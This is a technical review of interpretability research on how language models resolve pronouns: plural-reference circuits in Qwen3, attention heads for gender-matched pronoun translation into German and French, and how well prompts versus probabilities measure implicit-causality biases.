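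Controls can show how much the search itself contributes to a score. In a study of how the Alpaca model compares prices, Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one, and the IIA fell from 0.83 to 0.53. When they ran the search on an untrained model, the IIA reached up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but it fell to zero when they changed the instructions or the surrounding text. In the trained model, the subspace still worked after such changes. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could steer an untrained network if its hidden layer was large enough. Transfer to new settings is thus better evidence than a high score on texts like those used for training. A natural next step would be to test the pronoun subspaces on differently worded texts, or on texts that introduce the customer first.

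Even a subspace that the model uses may not contain what its name suggests. In an experiment by Geiger and colleagues, a subspace of BERT seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that it could be split into two parts that stored the identities of the words. A "binding" subspace might similarly contain only the answer "she" and nothing about the technician.

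Two texts that end with gaps about different people could distinguish these possibilities. In the base text, the technician uses "they", the customer uses "she", and the gap is about the customer. In the source text, the technician uses "he", the customer uses "they", and the gap is about the technician. If the patch transfers a finished answer, the model should output "he". If it transfers a pointer to the technician, the model should look up the technician in the base text and output "they". If the patch has no effect, the output should remain "she".

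With only three pronouns, the test can't always show that all the hypotheses are wrong. In the technician example, binding, recency and stereotype predict "they", "she" and "he", so every possible answer matches one of them. Trinley and colleagues left out "xe" because models usually split it into several tokens, and they used at most one distractor sentence. The texts are also English templates, which always introduce the technician first except in the head experiments. In most of the study, the pronoun bound to the technician is therefore also the first pronoun in the text.

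## Choosing a singular or plural pronoun for two entities

In the pronoun fidelity texts, each gap takes a pronoun for one person. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model can also choose "them" to refer to both women. Leaving aside singular "they", "them" can't refer to Mary or her sister alone, so using it requires treating the two women as a group. "When John saw Mary and her bike, he waved at" has the same grammar, but "them" sounds odd there.

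*Remarks on Plural Anaphora* (Eschenbach, Habel and colleagues, 1989) proposes an explanation for this contrast, in which a reader keeps a mental record of each entity in a text and can add two of them to form a third, such as the sum Michael ⊕ Maria. On this account, the reader does so only if something connects the two entities, and the most important condition is that they are the same kind of thing. After "Michael and Maria were at the park with Peter", a later "they" can include Peter. If "their frisbee" replaces "Peter", "they" excludes the frisbee, even if the couple took it along. The word "and" can force an unlikely sum, as in "Michael and his frisbee were at the park", but the result is strange unless the context connects the two, for example if Michael's children are searching for both.

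Eschenbach and colleagues also asked whether a reader forms the sum on reaching "Maria" or only when a plural pronoun requires it. They preferred the early option, with the individuals remaining available alongside the sum, because "He had a great time" is as natural a continuation as "They had a great time". A language model could likewise represent the sum at the second noun or form it just before producing the pronoun.

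### What leads people to use "they"

Sanford and Lockhart tested the effect of "and" by asking people to continue sentences. People used plural pronouns more often after "Aileen and Steve ran into the cinema" than after "Aileen ran into the cinema with Steve". But they still used a singular pronoun nearly half the time after the sentence with "and", as Albrecht and Clifton (1998) point out in *Accessing singular antecedents in conjoined phrases*.

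Picking one person out of a pair takes readers extra time. Albrecht and Clifton had 40 students read short stories containing the sentence "He appreciated all of the help", where "He" meant Stan. The students took 2,073 milliseconds to read that sentence when an earlier one mentioned "Stan and Pam", and 1,857 milliseconds when it mentioned Stan alone.

The roles of the two people also affect the choice of pronoun. *Constraints on the formation of plural reference objects* (Moxey, Sanford and colleagues, 2004) compared "John and Mary were painting the flat", "John was painting the flat with Mary" and "John was painting the flat for Mary". According to *The effect of referring expression on antecedent-grouping choice in plural reference resolution* (Çokal and Sturt, 2017), people continued with "they" most often after "and", less often after "with" and least often after "for". John and Mary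 both paint in the "and" and "with" versions, so the difference between those two suggests that the conjunction also has an effect.

Pennington (2008) reports that Koh and Clifton found people more likely to group entities from the same broad category, such as humans. Koh and Clifton also had people continue the text "Tom sang with Jim and Tony at the school. They". People said that "they" meant all three men in 88% of cases, compared with 61% when Tom recognised Jim and Tony instead of singing with them.

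These factors seem to influence pronoun selection more than pronoun interpretation. Moxey and colleagues found that people wrote fewer plural continuations when a text introduced one character by name and the other by a role description, but this did not weaken the reading advantage for plural pronouns. Similarly, Pennington found that Spanish speakers produced more plural references when two people shared a role, but the 22 people in a reading experiment did not read plural references to such pairs significantly faster. Pennington's explanation is that a reader has only one possible group to link a plural pronoun to, whereas a writer still has to choose between referring to the group and referring to its members.

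### The model's preferences

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, tested whether language models have the same preferences and which components produce them. They varied the conjunction, the second entity and its gender in 349 prompts, and measured the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one. They then fitted a regression, whose coefficients imply these average differences:

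| Second entity | With "and" | With "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | +0.42 | −0.40 |
| David | +0.33 | −0.34 |
| her sister | +0.22 | −0.52 |
| her brother | +0.13 | −0.46 |
| her bike | −0.53 | −0.63 |

The first entity is Mary in every row, and a positive number means a preference for "them". As in the human experiments, joining the entities with "and" favours the plural, and so does using entities of a similar kind. The preference for "them" is weaker for "Mary and her sister" than for "Mary and Emma", which resembles the finding about names and role descriptions. The second entity's gender had a small effect, which was not statistically significant in the "and" prompts.

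Dang and colleagues did not test people, so the agreement is with earlier human experiments that used different sentences. In "John was painting the flat with Mary", both people paint. In "John saw Mary with her sister", the phrase "with her sister" may describe only Mary's situation when John saw her, which would make "her" a natural continuation. The strong effect of "with" in the model could partly reflect this difference.

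In the bike prompts, a model could also avoid "them" because people rarely wave at bicycles, even if it has no general reluctance to group a person with an object. The regression allowed for differences in the average effect of the 27 verb phrases, but that doesn't remove the problem if most of the verbs call for a person. A better test would use a verb that suits both entities, as in "When John saw Mary and her bike, he photographed".

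### The patching experiments

To find the components responsible, Dang and colleagues used activation patching and path patching with 300 prompts per condition. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. The base input was a prompt that favours "them", such as the one about Mary and her sister. The source input either changed the second entity, for example to "her bike", or changed "and" to "with".

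They measured each patch by the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun:

$$M = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{base}}} \times 100$$

If a patch lowers the probability of "them" from 0.60 to 0.45, then $M = -25$. A negative value means that the patch made the plural pronoun less likely.

This measure has two weaknesses compared with a logit difference. A fall from 0.04 to 0.03 also gives −25, although it hardly affects the model's behaviour. And $M$ doesn't include the probability of the singular pronoun, so it can have the same value whether a patch moves the model from "them" to "her" or just makes any pronoun less likely, for instance by moving probability to "the".

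Dang and colleagues identified three kinds of head. "L17H9" means head 9 in layer 17.

| Head | Result of intervention | Attention pattern | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| L13H6, pronoun interpretation | effect of about 25% | "her" attends to "Mary", "he" to "John" | records which mentions corefer |
| L17H9, plurality formation | strongest effect on the selection heads' value vector at "sister" | "at" attends to all of "Mary and her sister" | builds the group |
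| L23H12 and L23H13, pronoun selection | strongest effects on the plural pronoun | "at" attends to "Mary" and "sister" | choose the antecedents and the pronoun |

They propose that information passes through the heads in the order this table lists them. The interpretation head tracks who is who, the plurality formation heads (several in layers 15 to 21, of which L17H9 is the strongest) represent the group, and the selection heads use that representation to choose "them".

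### Why the keys and values matter but the query doesn't

The last step of the circuit is the best supported. Layer 23 was the only attention layer with a direct effect on the output, and patching its heads 12 and 13 reduced the probability of "them" the most. Dang and colleagues then patched these two heads' query, key and value vectors separately.

The query belongs to the last token, "at", while the relevant key and value belong to "sister". Replacing the key or the value with its counterpart from the other run greatly reduced the probability of "them", but replacing the query had no effect.

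So the head's query seems to be much the same in both prompts, perhaps matching any entity that John might have waved at. "Sister" matches this query better than "bike" does, and it also supplies different information once the head attends to it. By contrast, in the GPT-2 small circuit for choosing between John and Mary, the S-inhibition heads change the query of the name movers.

The query could still be essential despite the null result, because a query for the recipients of a wave would be the same in both runs. The comparison between keys and queries may also have been uneven. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 16 heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values, and under the usual arrangement heads 12 and 13 share one set. Patching their shared key would then alter both selection heads, whereas patching a query alters only one unless the experimenter patches both queries.

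It is also unclear whether the key and value at "sister" represent a group. The source prompt has "bike" in that position, so the replacement vectors come from a noun that doesn't refer to a person. That difference alone could explain the drop, as the difference in gender could with Mary and Mark.

The prompts that change "and" to "with" avoid this confound, because "sister" stays the same. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "sister" can still differ between the two prompts, since the conjunction comes before it. If the model represented the group at "sister", patching that vector should change the pronoun. But Dang and colleagues report considerable effects only at the altered word and the last token, which here are "and" and "at". Taken at face value, this suggests that the conjunction affects the last token without going through "sister", and that the model combines the two cues near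 the end of the prompt. The model would then be closer to the late option that Eschenbach and colleagues rejected for people.

### Does L17H9 build the group?

The attention pattern of L17H9 fits its proposed role because it covers the second entity only when the model would tend to use "them". From the last token, the head attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", with slightly more weight on "and" and "sister". In the bike prompts, its attention stops at "her". When "with" replaces "and", it attends to "Mary" and "with" but hardly at all to "sister".

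However, the pattern describes attention from "at", whereas path patching showed that L17H9 affects the selection heads' value vectors at "sister". L17H9's output at the token "at" cannot reach those vectors, because "at" comes later in the text. To explain the effect, we would need to know what L17H9 attends to from "sister".

L17H9's output at the last token, "at", could influence the selection heads through their query, but patching the query had no effect. The output could still affect the pronoun through the last token's own key and value, or through the MLPs. L17H9's attention suggests that it gathers information about the group at the last token and passes it to the selection heads, but this remains a hypothesis, and the patching results don't support the route through the query.

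For the selection heads, the link between attention and output is better established, because patching a key changes where a head attends. Dang and colleagues also found that the more these heads attended to the second entity relative to the first, the more the model favoured the plural (r = 0.78 for L23H12 and 0.77 for L23H13). This correlation is weaker evidence than the key patch, because they calculated it over the plural and singular prompts together. If the plural prompts had more attention on the second entity and a higher probability of "them", the correlation would appear even if attention and pronoun choice were unrelated within each set.

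### The "coreference map"

L13H6 is the head most relevant to pronoun interpretation. In this head, "her" attends to "Mary" and "he" to "John". When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the prompt, that pronoun attended to "Mary and her sister", most strongly to "and" and "sister". The researchers suggest the head works as a "coreference map", in which each mention attends to earlier mentions of the same entity.

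The intervention doesn't test this, because all the patching results come from the altered word and the last token, neither of which is a pronoun. The 25% effect must therefore come from what L13H6 does at one of those positions, but the head was named a "pronoun interpretation head" for what it does at "her" and "he". In the bike prompts, patching the head at "her" could not have had any effect, because the two prompts are identical up to that word.

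Gender matching is a simpler explanation for the attention pattern than coreference tracking. John is the only man in the example and Mary is the only woman mentioned before "her", so a head that matched pronouns to names by gender would produce the same links.

An experiment could test the map with a prompt whose answer depends on it, such as "John saw Mary and her sister. The woman with Mary was the sister of", where the answer is "Mary". The experimenter would force L13H6 to attend from "her" to "John" instead of "Mary". If the model changed its answer to "John", the head's link would be helping to determine whose sister she is. Repeating Mary's name in the second sentence might give the answer away, so "The other woman was the sister of" would be safer.

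### What patching adds to the behavioural result

The regression shows that the model gives "them" a higher probability in roughly the places where people prefer it. It doesn't show whether the model selects singular or plural while processing the two nouns, or uses information from the nouns again when it predicts a pronoun. The patching results favour the second possibility for at least part of the decision, because information read from "sister" as late as layer 23 still changes the probability of "them".

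These results don't explain why the model's preferences resemble those of people. Human readers may group Mary with her sister because both can take part in the same events. A model could reach similar preferences by learning that "them" is common after two words for people joined by "and". Either process would make the key and value at "sister" important.

Dang and colleagues also checked whether the circuit generalises. They found similar heads in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium. In Qwen3-1.7B, they found the same attention patterns with a new template, using prompts such as "Yesterday, John saw Mary and her sister and waved at", though the evidence from this template is limited to attention.

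### Sufficiency, MLPs and grammatical number

No experiment has tested whether these heads are enough to produce the behaviour. Patching bike activations into the sister prompt shows that the heads help maintain the preference for "them". The reverse patch would show whether they can create it. A faithfulness test like Wang and colleagues' would go further. Dang and colleagues say they focused on what individual components do rather than on finding a complete circuit.

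The explanation is particularly incomplete for the MLPs. Patching a late MLP strongly affected the probability of "them", but that MLP's role is unknown. It might turn information about two people into the word "them", or do some of the grouping that the paper attributes to attention heads.

Dang and colleagues are also unsure whether the circuit is specific to coreference or responds to grammatical number in general. Verbs could help distinguish the two, because "Mary and her bike" takes a plural verb ("were", not "was") even though "them" is an awkward way to refer to the pair. If the same heads promoted "were" after "Mary and her bike", they would be responding to the grammar of the phrase. If they mattered for "them" but not for "were", the case for a mechanism that groups entities would be stronger.

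### Groups without a joining phrase

In all the prompts, only a conjunction or "with" separates the two entities. None of the prompts has split antecedents, as in "Michael met Maria at the cinema. They had a great time." Here Michael is the subject of "met" and Maria is its object, so there is no single phrase for a head like L17H9 to cover.

Eschenbach and colleagues observed that verbs differ in how strongly they suggest that people form a group. After "Michael met Peter and Maria in the pub", "they" probably refers to all three. After "Michael watched Peter and Maria in the pub", it more likely refers only to Peter and Maria. This contrast could be tested with two prompts that differ only in the verb: "Mary met Sue at the cinema. John waved at" and "Mary watched Sue at the cinema. John waved at". If patching the verb's activations changed the probability of "them", the model would be using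 the described event to determine whether the two women form a group.

A group can also take a singular pronoun. In "The engineer hooked up the engine to the boxcar and sent it to London", "it" can refer to the train the two parts now form. Çokal, Filik and colleagues found in three experiments (*Anaphoric reference to mereological entities*) that joining two objects this way makes the whole a possible referent for a singular pronoun, and a more prominent one than either part. If a model switched from "them" to "it" when "hooked up" replaced "separated", $M$ would show a loss of plurality, even though the model might have grouped the objects more closely.

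## Translating a pronoun whose gender depends on its antecedent

English uses "it" for both a chicken and a road, so a model can write a correct English sentence without showing which noun it has linked to the pronoun. German pronouns match the grammatical gender of the noun they stand for, with "er" for masculine nouns, "sie" for feminine ones and "es" for neuter ones. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" becomes "es", because "Huhn" (chicken) is neuter. If "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" becomes "sie", because "Straße" (road) is feminine. A German translation therefore shows which noun the model has linked to the pronoun, provided that the candidate nouns differ in gender.

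To translate the pronoun into German, the model has to find the antecedent and then choose a pronoun that matches the gender of the German noun it used for that antecedent. Most of the difficulty probably lies in finding the antecedent, since matching the gender seems easy. *GRUFF* (2026), which tests pronoun fidelity in German, found that language models' traditional pronouns agreed almost perfectly with the gender of the noun, with or without an introductory sentence.

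### Contrastive test sets

*A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) introduced ContraPro, a set of 12,000 examples from film and television subtitles. In one example, a sentence about a bat precedes "It could get tangled in your hair". The German word for "bat", "Fledermaus", is feminine, so the correct translation begins with "Sie". ContraPro also includes two wrong translations, which only replace "Sie" with "Er" or "Es".

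The model doesn't have to translate anything. The experimenter gives it the English text $x$ and measures the probability it assigns to each German version. The model passes if

$$P(y_{\text{right}} \mid x) > \max_i P(y_{\text{wrong},i} \mid x)$$

Each of the three pronouns is correct in 4,000 examples, so random guessing scores 33%. The balance matters because "es" is by far the most common translation of "it". One 2018 system that read a single sentence at a time got 85% of the "es" examples right but only 17% of the "er" examples. The best system that Müller and colleagues tested scored 60% overall.

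*Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) calls this the dominant way to test such long-range phenomena. *Divide and Rule* (2021) describes the French counterpart, the Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset (LCPT), which has 3,500 examples for each of four pronouns: "il" and "elle" for "it", and "ils" and "elles" for "they". Each correct pronoun is paired with only one incorrect alternative, so random guessing scores 50%.

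Passing the test shows only that the model assigns the correct translation a higher probability than the incorrect ones. Müller and colleagues point out that the model might produce a different translation if it had to write its own. The test also supplies a correct German translation of the preceding sentences, which sometimes contains the pronoun being tested. In "What's with the door? It won't open. Is it locked?", the German for the second sentence contains "sie". A model can repeat that pronoun without identifying "the door" as the antecedent, much like the recency strategy in pronoun fidelity.

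*Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes an earlier, stricter French set, made by hand. It keeps the English fixed but translates the antecedent in several ways, some masculine and some feminine. The right pronoun depends on the French noun, so a model can't succeed by associating an English noun with one French pronoun.

### Setting a head's attention by hand

*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (Mąka, Semerci and colleagues, 2024) tested which heads link the pronoun to its antecedent in two translation models. OPUS-MT, used for English to German, has 6 layers with 8 heads each. A 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, used for English to German and French, has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers with 16 heads each. In both models, an encoder reads all the English text before a decoder writes the translation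 from left to right, so the model has access to "tired" or "wide" before it chooses a pronoun.

The researchers fine-tuned the models to use preceding sentences: up to one or up to three for OPUS-MT, and up to one for NLLB-200. These versions scored 78% to 79% on ContraPro, and NLLB-200 scored 92% on LCPT. For every head, they measured the average attention along five links:

| From | To | Part of the model |
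|---|---|---|
| English pronoun | English antecedent | encoder |
| German or French pronoun | English antecedent | cross-attention |
| German or French pronoun | English pronoun | cross-attention |
| German or French pronoun | its antecedent, where the model predicts that noun | decoder |
| German or French pronoun | its antecedent, where the model reads that noun | decoder |

Cross-attention lets the decoder read the encoder's vectors. The last two links differ because a decoder predicts "Fledermaus" at one position and receives it as input at the next. Similarly, attention "from" the German pronoun means attention from the position where the model predicts the pronoun.

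They then set the attention to a chosen value $C$, usually 0.01 or 0.99, by changing the raw score of the antecedent before the softmax:

$$\tilde{H} = \log\left(\frac{C}{n(1-C)}\sum_{k} e^{H_k}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the antecedent, and the sum covers the raw scores $H_k$ of all other tokens. As an invented example, suppose "Fledermaus" is one token with a raw score of 0, and the other tokens' exponentials add up to 9. Since $e^0 = 1$, the noun gets 10% of the attention. Raising this to 99% requires $e^{\tilde{H}} = 99 \times 9 = 891$, or a raw score of about 6.8. The other tokens share the remaining 1% in the same proportions as before.

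Changing an attention score changes how the head weights the value vectors that the model computed for this text. This adds no new information, so unlike activation patching it needs no second input, but the experimenter has to know where the antecedent is.

Setting an attention weight by hand can also push a head further from its normal behaviour than copying weights from another prompt, as Vig and colleagues did with GPT-2. The head produces the copied weights on real text, but it may never put 99% of its attention on a single noun. Raising one weight also takes attention away from every other word, including some the head may need. Mąka and colleagues therefore disregarded any loss of accuracy at 0.99, and they also disregarded gains at 0.01.

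### Heads that matter, heads that don't, and heads that could

The largest effects in OPUS-MT came from the decoder. In the next table, "d-6-4" is head 4 in decoder layer 6, "c" stands for cross-attention, and "forced" means the researchers set the head's attention to 0.99. The "tuned" columns come from a later experiment in which they trained the head to attend this way.

| Head and what it attends to | One preceding sentence: forced | Tuned | Three preceding sentences: forced | Tuned |
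|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.4% | – | 79.1% | – |
| d-6-4, German antecedent (predicted) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| d-6-6, German antecedent (predicted) | 81.2% | 80.0% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| d-6-7, German antecedent (read) | 81.2% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.9% |
| c-5-1, English "it" | 80.8% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Head d-6-4 attends to the antecedent in the unmodified model. Reducing that attention to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, which is good evidence that the model normally relies on it. For a related group of heads, reducing the attention also lowered accuracy, but raising it to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. The researchers interpret this to mean that these heads already help as much as they can.

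Other heads attend to the antecedent with little effect. In NLLB-200, head 4 in the last encoder layer attends from the English pronoun to its English antecedent, but neither raising nor lowering this attention noticeably affected accuracy in German or French. An attention map alone therefore can't show that a head resolves the pronoun. Mąka and colleagues suggest that heads like head 4 serve other tasks. Another head could also be supplying the same information, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

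The third kind of head normally attends little to the antecedent, but forcing it to attend more improves accuracy. For example, forcing head d-10-6 in NLLB-200 to attend to the German antecedent raised the model's ContraPro score by about 3 points. When two helpful heads were forced at once, the combined gain fell short of the sum of their separate gains by less than 30%, so the heads are not simply substitutes for one another.

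The decoder's importance makes sense because the pronoun must match the German noun, whose gender the English noun doesn't determine. The most influential heads were in the upper layers. Mąka and colleagues suspect this is because the model must determine that the next word is a pronoun before a head can identify its antecedent. But the test may exaggerate the decoder's role because it supplies a correct German context. A system that had mistranslated "bat" could not rely on its own earlier output in the same way.

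### A usable route may not be a used one

The gain from d-10-6 shows that the head can get useful information from the noun and that later layers can use it to choose the pronoun. It doesn't show that the model normally chooses the pronoun this way, since the head hardly attends to the noun without the intervention. The intervention also does the hardest part of the task for the model, because the experimenter resolves the pronoun by directing the head to "Fledermaus".

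To test whether a head can learn to find the antecedent without being forced, Mąka and colleagues trained only the parameters that produce the head's queries and keys, using 8,347 examples from a separate dataset. With one preceding sentence, tuning d-6-4 gained 3.7 points, compared with 5.2 from forcing it. With three, tuning gained only 3.0 points, compared with 7.2. The training set had few distant antecedents, and the vectors that reach the head may not contain enough information to identify them. Overall translation quality hardly changed. The model can therefore learn to use this route in its normal processing, but the experiment doesn't show that the original model used it.

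The study doesn't test what happens when a head is directed to the wrong noun, which would be a useful control. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this test on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2. It forces four selected heads to attend only to the subject or only to a distracting noun, and compares them with four random heads. If the selected heads control agreement, the verb should agree with whichever noun they attend to. In translation, directing d-6-4 to a masculine noun instead of "Fledermaus" should make "er" more likely. If it doesn't, some of the gain may come from taking attention away from misleading words.

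### Heads shared between German and French

Mąka and colleagues list eight heads in NLLB-200 that behave similarly in German and French. Several attend to the expected word without affecting accuracy. Three of these attend from the translated pronoun to the English one, which may be ordinary word alignment rather than coreference. Decoder heads d-8-5 and d-9-12 are better candidates for a shared coreference mechanism because they attend to the antecedent and affect accuracy in both languages. Head d-10-3 also improves accuracy in both when forced, although it attends to the antecedent only moderately in German and hardly at all in French.

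Even these heads may share only a method for finding a noun. The intervention doesn't show whether they carry a gender representation common to both languages or information specific to each noun.

### Translation by large language models

In a follow-up, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Testing every combination of head and link in the largest model, EuroLLM 9B, would have taken an estimated 5,824 GPU hours on ContraPro alone. They instead used gradients to estimate which combinations would help and tested mainly the top 3%, which reduced the time to 175 hours.

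The models scored between 70% and 88% on ContraPro, so the larger systems were not uniformly better than the fine-tuned translation models of 2024. The main finding, that a head's attention to a word is a poor guide to the head's effect, also held. One head in EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly from the German pronoun to "it", but varying this attention from 0.01 to 0.99 made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that other heads perform the same function. Forcing the most promising heads in this model raised accuracy by about 3 points, and tuning them raised it by 1.0 to 2.7 points.

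The evidence that languages share attention heads is mixed. In gender tasks, the heads that attended most to the relevant words overlapped considerably between languages, but the heads that improved accuracy overlapped much less. A model may therefore find related words the same way in different languages but rely on different heads to choose the pronoun.

The follow-up also tested EuroLLM 1.7B on indirect object identification. Forcing one head to attend from the final position to the first mention of the repeated name increased the model's preference for the other name by more than 57%, so attention to a word doesn't necessarily make that word more likely. The head may suppress the name it attends to, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, or the intervention may have stopped it from attending to something unhelpful.

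Recent work also studies the reverse problem, in which an English pronoun determines the gender of a translated noun. If "he" refers to a housekeeper, the Italian noun should be masculine. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (*Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, 2025) tested NLLB-200, mBART and an Italian version of OPUS-MT on pairs of sentences that differed only in "he" or "she". The models assigned the right gender in 43% to 61% of individual sentences, but got both sentences right in only 6% to 38% of pairs. Single-sentence scores can therefore greatly overstate how much a model uses the pronoun. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) extended this approach to language models and found that training such as instruction tuning made them use the pronoun more and rely less on a default gender. Neither study establishes which attention heads are responsible, and Manna and colleagues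 observed attention without changing it.

In speech translation, the cue to gender may be the speaker's voice. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that models choose the gender of words about the speaker mainly by relying on words like "I", which have no gender in English but refer to the person whose voice the model has processed. This evidence comes from attribution, which scores how much each part of the input influenced the output, rather than from changes to internal activations.

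Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, intervened on gender itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, and chose one direction that responded to gender in several languages. Changing its strength while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French and German often reversed the gender in the output and seldom affected tense or number. The intervention sometimes failed or produced nonsense, and it typically required strengths outside the normal range. Like the gender directions in GPT-2, this direction can control the gender of the output, but that does not show how the model identifies the antecedent.

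A test of that step could use two German contexts for the same English text, one with the feminine "Fledermaus" and one with the masculine "Flughund" (flying fox). The experimenter would hold the attention of a head such as d-6-4 fixed and replace only the value vector it reads at "Fledermaus" with the one from "Flughund". If "er" became more likely, the head would be passing on the noun's gender. Shifting the head's attention to a different noun in the same text would then test whether the noun it attends to determines the pronoun.

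## Ambiguous pronouns: what prompts measure and what interventions could add

To find out which man a model takes "he" to mean in "Nick offended Steve. He", researchers usually ask the model or let it continue the text, and the result depends on which they do. A German translation can't show the model's reading, because "er" could refer to either man. Neither can the probability the model gives to "he", because it covers both readings.

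Verbs like "offended" suggest which person caused the event. Psychologists call this implicit causality. After "John infuriated Bill", people tend to say more about John, and after "John praised Bill", more about Bill. If the experimenter supplies the next word, "He", people pick John more often than they otherwise would, whichever verb came before. The usual explanation is that writers use pronouns more readily for the subject of the previous sentence, so the pronoun is itself evidence for John:

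$$P(\text{John}\mid\text{he}) = \frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{John})\,P(\text{John})}{P(\text{he}\mid\text{John})\,P(\text{John}) + P(\text{he}\mid\text{Bill})\,P(\text{Bill})}$$

Here $P(\text{John})$ is the probability that the next sentence starts by mentioning John, whether by name or by pronoun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 0.3 after "praised", and that writers use "he" 80% of the time for John but 40% of the time for Bill. The probability that "he" is John is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%.

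### One pronoun, four formats

Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, tested whether language models show the same two effects. They used 137 verbs that favour the subject and 134 that favour the object, always with two names of the same gender. In the interpretation task the text ended with a pronoun. In the production task it ended before one, and the model had to indicate whom the next sentence would be about. (This differs from pronoun selection, where the entity is given and the model chooses the pronoun.)

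The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Each performed both tasks in four formats:

- a forced choice between the two names
- a yes-no question about whether the pronoun refers to the subject
- the probability of "yes" in answer to that question
- a free continuation, which the researchers read to see whom it was about

With yes-no questions, both Llama models and GPT-4o followed the verb's bias in both tasks. But in the forced choice, GPT-4o picked the subject so consistently that the researchers couldn't fit a statistical model. Qwen followed the verb's bias only in the forced-choice version of the interpretation task. The models' continuations resembled human behaviour least, although the human participants had also continued texts.

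Llama 70B came closest to the human results when it answered yes-no questions. All figures in this table are differences in percentage points:

| Effect on choosing the subject | People | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb type, production | 47.2 | 19.4 |
| Verb type, interpretation | 28.8 | 9.2 |
| Adding a pronoun, subject-favouring verbs | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| Adding a pronoun, object-favouring verbs | 35.2 | 31.0 |

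The model was much less sensitive to the verb than people were, but adding a pronoun affected it about as much as it affected people. The similar pronoun effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because the yes-no question always named the subject. Any general tendency to say "yes" therefore counts as a preference for the subject. This tendency can't explain the effect of the verb, because the question was the same for both kinds of verb. It could contribute to the effect of the pronoun, because the two tasks used differently worded questions that may elicit "yes" at different rates. The production question also mentioned "the pronoun of the next sentence", whereas people in the original task were free to use a name.

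Continuations may leave the pronoun ambiguous. When a model continued "Nick offended Steve. He" with a decision to apologise, Lam and colleagues could tell that "he" was Nick. They had to discard a continuation of "Zack divorced Paul. He" about moving to another city, because either man might have moved. Llama 8B produced 54 ambiguous continuations among 1,082 responses.

### Why the formats disagree

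A direct question tests both whether a model can make a linguistic judgement and whether it can report one. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, separated the two by comparing models' answers with the probabilities they assign to words. For example, an experimenter can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask which word is likely to come next. In six models, direct probabilities generally did as well as or better than questions, and the two methods agreed less as the question became less like ordinary word prediction. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Similarly, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no sign in 21 open models that a model's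 answers predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's probabilities would.

Probabilities don't always outperform prompts. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, studied emphasis, as in "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" versus "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book". Probabilities beat chance in all 17 models, but a forced choice did much better in the larger Gemma 4 models, reaching 95.3% in the best case. Pasternak suggests that probabilities are noisier here because models seldom add such emphasis unprompted. Yes-no questions did worst in this study, whereas they gave Lam and colleagues their most human-like results. The studies also used different standards, since Pasternak's sentences had right answers and Lam and colleagues measured resemblance to people. Neither study is enough to justify choosing one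 format as the best for pronouns.

Work on causal questions shows how an intervention can help when two prompt formats give different results. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave models texts that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.26 on a yes-no question about these texts, but 0.99 when it chose between two labelled arrows showing the direction of cause and effect. For 42 items that the model got wrong, the researchers replaced its state at the last token with the state from a matching item that agreed with common sense. This corrected 57% of the answers, well above the rate for the controls. Exchanging the value along a single direction had no detectable effect.

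So the model can get the yes-no question wrong even though it has the information to answer correctly in another format. The patch is less informative about where that information comes from. It was applied at layer 27, close to the output, so it may have transferred an already computed "yes" or "no" from the other item.

### Asking whether a pronoun is ambiguous

Before their work on the plural circuit, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025) showed in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* another kind of disagreement, between models' answers to different prompts. In "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. Asked directly whether "it" was ambiguous, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B always said yes. They also correctly called the pronoun unambiguous in 97.7% of simple control sentences, so they weren't calling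 every pronoun ambiguous. Yet when the researchers offered a list of referents that included "any of the above", the models almost never chose that option, and usually chose the first object.

These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since someone can think "it" is ambiguous and still consider the engine the most likely referent. The models' treatment of the train is harder to defend. They mentioned the train in only about 11% of cases when asked to list every possible referent, but accepted it about 60% of the time when a question suggested it. Aya accepted the train almost as often after "detached", when there was no longer a train.

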